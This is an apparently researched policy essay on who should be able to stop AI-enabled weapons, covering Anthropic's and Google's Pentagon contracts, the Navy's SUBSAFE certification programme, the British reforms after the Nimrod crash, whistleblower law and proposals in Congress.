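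Liguori also said that colleagues were afraid to speak up. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Both may be true, since employees can fear for their careers even when rules protect them. Neither resignation is known to have changed Google's terms.

### Would a less careful company do the work anyway?

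A manager who wants to sign can tell reluctant engineers that if their company refuses, a less careful one will take the contract. The part about another company taking the contract has held up well. After Google left Maven, Palantir took over part of the work and the system grew. In 2026, OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic's deadline passed, and within about nine weeks eight companies had agreements for classified networks.

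The evidence on whether the replacement companies are less careful is mixed. No public comparison shows whether Palantir took less care with Maven than Google would have done. In 2026 the written limits got weaker, from Anthropic's ban to OpenAI's reference to existing rules and then to Google's "should not". But OpenAI kept control of its safety software and says it can check independently that nobody crosses its limits, whereas Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude after delivery. OpenAI may therefore be able to watch its model more closely than Anthropic could.

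The claim also assumes that a careful company could have kept both the work and its safeguards, but the Pentagon would not renew Anthropic's two limits. If Anthropic had accepted the work without them, the military could have used Claude instead of a rival's model for all lawful uses. A careful company that accepts those terms can still train and test its model better and warn users about faults, but it gives up the contractual limits that distinguished it from its rivals.

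How much this remaining care is worth depends on how many more mistakes the rival's model would make, and on how long the refusal keeps AI out of the task. Let *c* be the number of harmful mistakes a year with the careful company's model, *r* the number with the rival's, and *d* the share of the contract period during which nobody's model is in use. Refusal leads to fewer mistakes by AI if

(1 − *d*)*r* < *c*, or in other words *d* > 1 − *c*/*r*.

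If the rival's model made 25 per cent more mistakes, the refusal would have to delay its use by more than one year in five to reduce the total number of mistakes. The delay would have to be longer still if the count included the mistakes that people make without AI. There was hardly any delay in 2026, because the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in April while it brought in others, according to Axios. On this narrow measure, Anthropic's refusal helped only if its rivals' models are at least as reliable as Claude for the same tasks. Nobody has published error rates that would settle this.

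Those who defend refusal reply that refusing makes it harder for the Pentagon to go ahead. The Pentagon had to plan the removal of a model its forces were using in a war, find other suppliers and defend itself in two courts. But it now has eight suppliers, so another refusal would cause it much less trouble. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said when Google signed that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority.

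Refusal had a clearer effect on what the public knows. Anthropic's lawsuits put its private negotiations on record, and OpenAI published part of its contract because people were asking whether it had accepted what Anthropic had turned down. Critics could then point to gaps in the contract, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days. But the effect faded quickly. Google's contract drew less scrutiny two months later, although its known terms were weaker. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter opposing it.

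When a company signs because a rival would do it anyway, it also makes that argument true for the next company. Google could defend its contract by pointing to OpenAI and xAI, which had already signed. Turner thought a joint refusal by Anthropic and Google might have changed the outcome, and it would have left the Pentagon with fewer good models to choose from. But to succeed, the refusal would have needed OpenAI and xAI as well, and Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic.

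Heidy Khlaaf, a former systems safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, objects to leaving these decisions to companies, whether they sign or refuse. The 2025 contracts call for the companies to forecast the risks of their own models for the Pentagon. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should make the forecasts instead. Such assessors could test doubts about reliability like Kirsch's.

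## When should a safety objection be able to stop a weapon?

Independent assessors could measure how often a weapon's software fails, but somebody would still have to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable in war. Today command, meaning the officers and officials who can order a weapon into use, usually decides, and safety engineers only advise. The alternative is to let an engineer's objection stop a weapon until someone resolves it, as the US Navy does with its submarines.

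### The case for command

Voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, but not an engineer or the head of a software company. If a supplier's private rule keeps a weapon from the front and soldiers die for lack of it, the public has little power over the supplier. This argument against a supplier's veto is weaker when the government hides the results, as the Pentagon has done with its full report on the Minab school strike.

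Commanders also know about dangers that no test covers. An engineer can measure how often a jammer disturbs the navigation of passing aircraft, but the base commander knows how many drones flew over last week, and that without the jammer the guards will fire machine guns at them, toward a town.

Soldiers can die from waiting for equipment as well as from faults in it. While US forces in Iraq waited for large numbers of mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a buried bomb, they patrolled in vehicles that protected them less. It is hard to say how many lives earlier delivery would have saved, because the bombs, routes and tactics also changed. The episode is also poor evidence against safety engineers, since slow purchasing can have many other causes.

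The two risks can be compared. Suppose that a weapon saves *s* lives a week, that a fault in it kills *h* people a week, and that engineers need *d* weeks to find and fix the fault. If the army waits for them, it loses the *sd* lives the weapon would have saved. If it uses the faulty weapon for all *T* weeks of a war, the fault kills *hT* people. Of these two choices, waiting is better if

*hT* > *sd*.

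A weapon might save ten lives a week but have a fault that kills one person a week and takes eight weeks to fix. If the army waits for the fix, 80 people whom the weapon would have saved will die. The army should still wait if the war will last two years, because the unfixed fault would kill about 104 people in that time, but not if the war will last one year, because the fault would then kill 52.

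The army could do better than either by using the weapon while the engineers work on it. The fault would then kill eight people before the engineers fixed it, and the army would lose none of the benefit. This is a strong reason to overrule an engineer who wants to wait, but it depends on somebody making the repair. The Chinook's manufacturer eventually updated the engine software, but the US Air Force kept older nuclear bombs in service for years after Sandia asked for changes. A temporary approval therefore needs an end date, which the urgent-need waiver in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lacks.

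### The case for the engineer

Rank gives an officer authority over a weapon but no knowledge of how it fails. Thiokol's managers had no new measurements of cold rubber when they reversed their engineers' advice about cold O-rings. In the example above, the commander can better judge *s*, the lives a weapon would save, but the engineer can better judge *h*, so a commander who overrules the engineer about *h* is guessing.

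Autonomy makes the engineers' knowledge more important. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that as a system becomes more autonomous, its developers' decisions increasingly determine what happens. She thinks developers are responsible for what their AI systems do. If they are, it is hard to justify giving them no say in where those systems are used.

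The formula also gives every life equal weight, but the people applying it may not. The lives a weapon saves are mostly those of the army's own soldiers, while its mistakes may kill civilians in another country. Those civilians can't vote for or against the government that accepts the risk, and nobody represents them at the meeting. An engineer can't speak for them, but may be the only person there whose job is to include their deaths in the risk estimate.

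Urgency is also easy to claim. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" seven weeks before the United States attacked Iran. In Iraq in 2003, commanders reasonably feared a heavy missile attack that never came. An official who wants to override a safety objection should have to produce evidence of the threat, even when it is a forecast. For instance, the official could say how many attacks the weapon should stop each week and what the troops would use instead.

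Engineers are biased too, because they have a personal reason to ask for one more test. An inquiry may blame an engineer who approved a weapon that shot down a friendly aircraft, but nobody is likely to trace a soldier's death to a test that ran a month too long. This bias is a good argument against letting engineers veto everything.

### Can engineers judge reliability and leave policy to command?

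Some questions divide clearly between engineers, who judge whether a weapon works, and command, which decides whether to use it. Whether anyone could verify the Chinook's engine software in 1993 was a technical question, and the RAF's need for helicopters did not affect the answer. Going to war with Iran was a political decision, and an engineer's opinion on it counted for no more than any other citizen's.

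But a reliability figure already depends on a policy decision. An engineer who reports that a drone is right 95 per cent of the time must have decided what counts as right. Someone has to decide before the test whether a hit on a surrendering soldier counts as a success, and more engineering knowledge won't settle that question.

A weapon's reliability also depends on its mission. If engineers test a weapon among tanks and command then sends it into a town, even accurate test results can be misleading.

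Engineers can't work out from test results alone how many mistakes are acceptable. In the dispute over Claude, Amodei knew more about the model's errors, but the Pentagon had a better claim to decide how many a country should tolerate.

A more workable rule would separate findings from decisions. Engineers would have final authority over what the tests showed, under what conditions, and what nobody had tested. Command could accept a known error rate, but it could not change the figure, lower a hazard's rating to make approval easier to get, or describe an untested use as tested. If the evidence for a use was missing, the weapon could not be used that way unless a named official overrode the objection in writing for a limited time. Command could still overrule the engineers, but it could no longer claim that they had agreed.

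For a weapon that selects people as targets, there is a case for going further and requiring the engineers' agreement, because the harm is irreversible and the people at risk have no say. The US Navy has required such agreement for submarines for decades, so a military can work this way.

### How engineers can stop a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people on board. Two months later the Navy created its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). Sullivan, then in charge of the programme's technical requirements, explained it to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

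Nobody knows exactly why Thresher sank. The Navy thinks that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, that salt spray shorted the electrical equipment and the reactor shut down, and that ice then blocked the pipes carrying air to empty the ballast tanks. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that this did not delay the submarine. About 14 per cent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were substandard.

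The nuclear plant had been built to very exacting standards. Elsewhere on the submarine, workers treated the design criteria as goals instead of requirements, the president of the court of inquiry told Congress, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*

SUBSAFE turned those goals into requirements, but only for the parts that keep water out and get the submarine back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Certification works like this:

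1. The Navy writes the safety requirements into the contract for building or overhauling the submarine.
2. Workers track the materials and sign a record of each job, such as a weld or a pressure test. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence".
3. Independent reviewers check the records. The shipyard and the naval office that supervises it each state formally that the work complies.
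4. Auditors inspect a sample of the records and the installed equipment. In separate audits, they periodically examine the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters.
5. The programme manager presents the file to a certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must be present and must agree. Any of them can stop the process until someone has resolved the problem.
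6. The submarine goes on sea trials, and the Navy holds another review before it lifts the remaining restrictions. From then on, any work on the certified parts needs its own signed records.

The people who can stop a submarine's certification do not work for the programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule. If part of the submarine does not meet a requirement, the technical authority decides whether to grant a waiver. Under the general US safety standard, by contrast, the programme manager can accept a medium risk alone.

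SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail. If a signed record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however well somebody did it. Under that rule, the data missing on the night before the Challenger launch would have counted against launching rather than, as it did, against the engineers. Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, says that "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice" and gives pressure from cost and schedule as one reason for this checking.

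### How much did SUBSAFE achieve?

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy had lost no certified submarine by the time of Sullivan's testimony.

At the earlier rate, about 13 submarines would have sunk in those 40 years, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. The earlier period includes two world wars and many primitive submarines, and the rate may already have been falling by 1963. Sullivan was also describing his own organisation's success.

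SUBSAFE has weakened at least once. After a series of incidents in the mid-1980s, senior reviewers found complacency and reported that people were again beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had set up an independent safety and audit office in 1985. Its staff now take yearly training in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, has also invited Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied Challenger, to speak about how organisations gradually become unsafe.

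Since SUBSAFE began in 1963, the US Navy has not fought a war in which it was losing submarines and needed replacements within weeks. A wartime weapons programme may not have that advantage. SUBSAFE's record is therefore good evidence that engineers can resist pressure from budgets and timetables, but it is little guide to how they would fare in a war the country might lose.

### What Britain changed after the Nimrod fire

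In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had prepared a safety case, a document that should set out the evidence that an aircraft is safe. In his independent review, published in 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and had missed the danger.

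In 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate and audit military flying. It also made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life in the aircraft under their command.

The British arrangement relies more on responsibility and less on a veto. A duty holder can still reject an engineer's advice but can't easily claim afterwards that someone else was responsible for the risk. Under these rules, the Chinook's test engineers could have taken their concerns to a regulator outside the project. But the regulator is part of the ministry, so ministers could weaken it without asking Parliament to change the law.

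### Software that changes every week

A weld that passed inspection in March is normally unchanged in June. After a repair, engineers can list the affected parts and reinspect only those. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in situations the developer never meant to affect, so testers may have to repeat every test. If the model were updated weekly, their results would always apply to an old version.

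Suppliers matter too. NASA (2003) found that the Navy's separate nuclear propulsion programme was a very stable organisation with three main contractors and relatively few other suppliers. The Pentagon's AI office, by contrast, wants to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

SUBSAFE can cover software. The Navy adapted its rules for the Seawolf and Virginia classes of submarine, which steer by computer. But the Navy could specify in advance that a safe submarine stays watertight and can surface. Nobody has an equally clear physical test for whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

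An army could freeze a weapon's software for the length of an operation so that the safety evidence remains valid. But any tricks the enemy had found against that software would also keep working. In Ukraine, where both sides adapt quickly, drones that kept the same software for six months might become useless or start attacking decoys.

A better option may be to certify a small part of the weapon that seldom changes. For example, a simple circuit could prevent a drone's warhead from arming outside an area marked on a map, regardless of the AI model's output. Engineers could test that circuit thoroughly and still update the model every week. The circuit would protect a village outside the area but not a soldier trying to surrender inside it. For weapons aimed at people, the hardest judgement would still depend on the model, which keeps changing.

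Submarines and targeting systems also differ in who takes the risk. Many of the designers and senior managers of US submarines go to sea on the trials, but the developers of a targeting system are not among the people it will examine.

### Protection for people who speak up

An engineer who can't stop a weapon may be able to warn someone outside the programme. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing connected with a contract, including breaking the law and creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. To be protected, the employee has to report to someone on a list that includes members of Congress, inspectors general and officials who oversee the contract, but not newspapers.

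This law helps an engineer who discovers that a company has falsified a test. It helps much less in disputes over military AI, where the use may be lawful and officials may already know about the problem. It is also unclear whether "public" safety includes the safety of civilians in a foreign war. An engineer who objects on grounds of conscience has nothing to report under this law.

The law is also slow, and it protects the employee's job but doesn't stop the weapon. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate a complaint of retaliation, while in the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 12,000 targets in less than six weeks.

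California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models protects certain employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks. But the law's definition of those risks excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so it would have given little protection to Google employees who objected to "any lawful government purpose".

*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, has a section headed "Modification of whistleblower protections". It is among provisions on military personnel, so it may not apply to contractors' staff. Another section concerns "insider threat reporting" at large AI contractors. Companies look for insider threats to prevent leaks and sabotage, which is sensible when their models are on classified networks. But an engineer who copies test results for an inspector general can look much like someone preparing a leak, so the two sections would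 need to be consistent with each other.

### Limits in contracts and in the machine

A contract can give an objection legal force before anyone uses the system, but only while the customer wants that supplier. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits and then excluded the company. A customer can exclude a supplier more easily when it has more alternatives. A contractual limit is more useful if the contract also requires the customer to report errors, because the supplier's engineers would then learn about problems they could not have found in their own tests.

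A technical limit, such as a lock on a gun, works even if the user has never read the contract or disagrees with the reason for the limit. But whoever controls the lock can remove it. According to Bruce Blair, the US Air Force set its missile codes to zeros. A software restriction can be just as easy to remove if the army holds the source code. An army could also take a drone that recognises only vehicles and train it on footage of people, which requires data and skilled staff but no new aircraft.

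Some technical limits can't do what their supporters hope. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, published on GovInfo, would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safes that enable manual control when someone jams them. But a drone that has lost its only radio link can't receive manual commands, so its fail-safe would have to make it turn away or come down, and armies buy autonomy to avoid that.

### What Congress has proposed

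A defence secretary can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons on his own, but not a statute. In October Hegseth told officials to find regulations that slow the adoption of technology and that they could revise without Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

The Senate committee's draft contains one absolute ban. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon could not use AI or autonomous technology for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but could still use AI to choose the targets. For other weapons the ban is conditional. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target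 individuals in the United States.

These provisions address much the same issues as Anthropic's two limits, and they would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used. But Anthropic's contract ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, while the Senate draft would allow it with enough human judgement. The committee also drew on Kelly's bill, which requires that operators be able to stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". If that wording became law, a programme could answer an engineer's objection by saying that the weapon's design made a stop command impracticable. One expert told Small Wars Journal that, without ways to hold people accountable, the provision might preserve only the appearance of human control.

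Other proposals also have gaps. An amendment proposed by Representative Barrett of Michigan would tie its requirement for human judgement to the Pentagon's directive "or any successor regulation". The Pentagon could then change what the statute required by rewriting the directive, and it is already working on a rewrite. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary permit autonomous lethal force by personally signing a waiver, according to a summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The waiver provision is weaker than a ban, but it would at least identify who made the decision.

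The House plan is stronger on systems like Maven. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including the choice of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself, and they would not give anyone the power to stop such software.

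By mid-November none of these defence-bill provisions had become law. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version had stalled after a procedural vote, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran, although Democratic leaders had written most of its rules on autonomous weapons. Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote those rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

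Even if Congress passes a statute, the Pentagon may not obey it. War on the Rocks points out that the Trump administration has refused to follow some of Congress's recent instructions on defence, and that Congress would have to respond by cutting funds, holding hearings or impeaching officials. All of these take time. If a statute contains a waiver clause, the administration can set its requirements aside without relying on that delay. Congress passed sanctions on Russia in September, and Trump waived them within weeks.

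### Who could remove each safeguard in wartime

The times in this table are rough judgements, except for the one in Anthropic's case.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' power to stop certification, as in SUBSAFE | The Navy's leaders or the defence secretary, by changing the Navy's rules | Days |
| A regulator inside the ministry, as in Britain | Ministers | Days for an exemption, months for a reorganisation |
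| Whistleblower protection | Congress or a state legislature | Months, but command can use the weapon in the meantime |
| A limit in a contract | The customer, by excluding the supplier | Three days in Anthropic's case, though replacing the software takes months |
| A technical limit | Whoever holds the codes or can alter the software | Minutes with a code, weeks or longer for a redesign |
| A statute with a waiver | The official whom the statute names | As long as it takes to sign |
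| A statute without a waiver | Congress, by repeal | Weeks or months, unless the government ignores it |

A government that believes it is losing a war could remove nearly all of these safeguards, and it might sometimes be right to. The safeguards still differ in how many people must take part in removing them and how many others would find out. An official can accept a lower hazard rating without anyone outside the programme noticing. Overriding a SUBSAFE engineer would mean facing an open objection in front of the others at the certification meeting, and repealing a statute would require a public vote.

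Most of the proposals in Congress concern the soldier who supervises a weapon in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, likewise asked Congress to give members of the armed forces the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. None of these proposals appears to give a safety engineer a power like SUBSAFE's. A soldier with a stop button can react to what the weapon is visibly doing, but may not know about a fault an engineer found in a test six months earlier.
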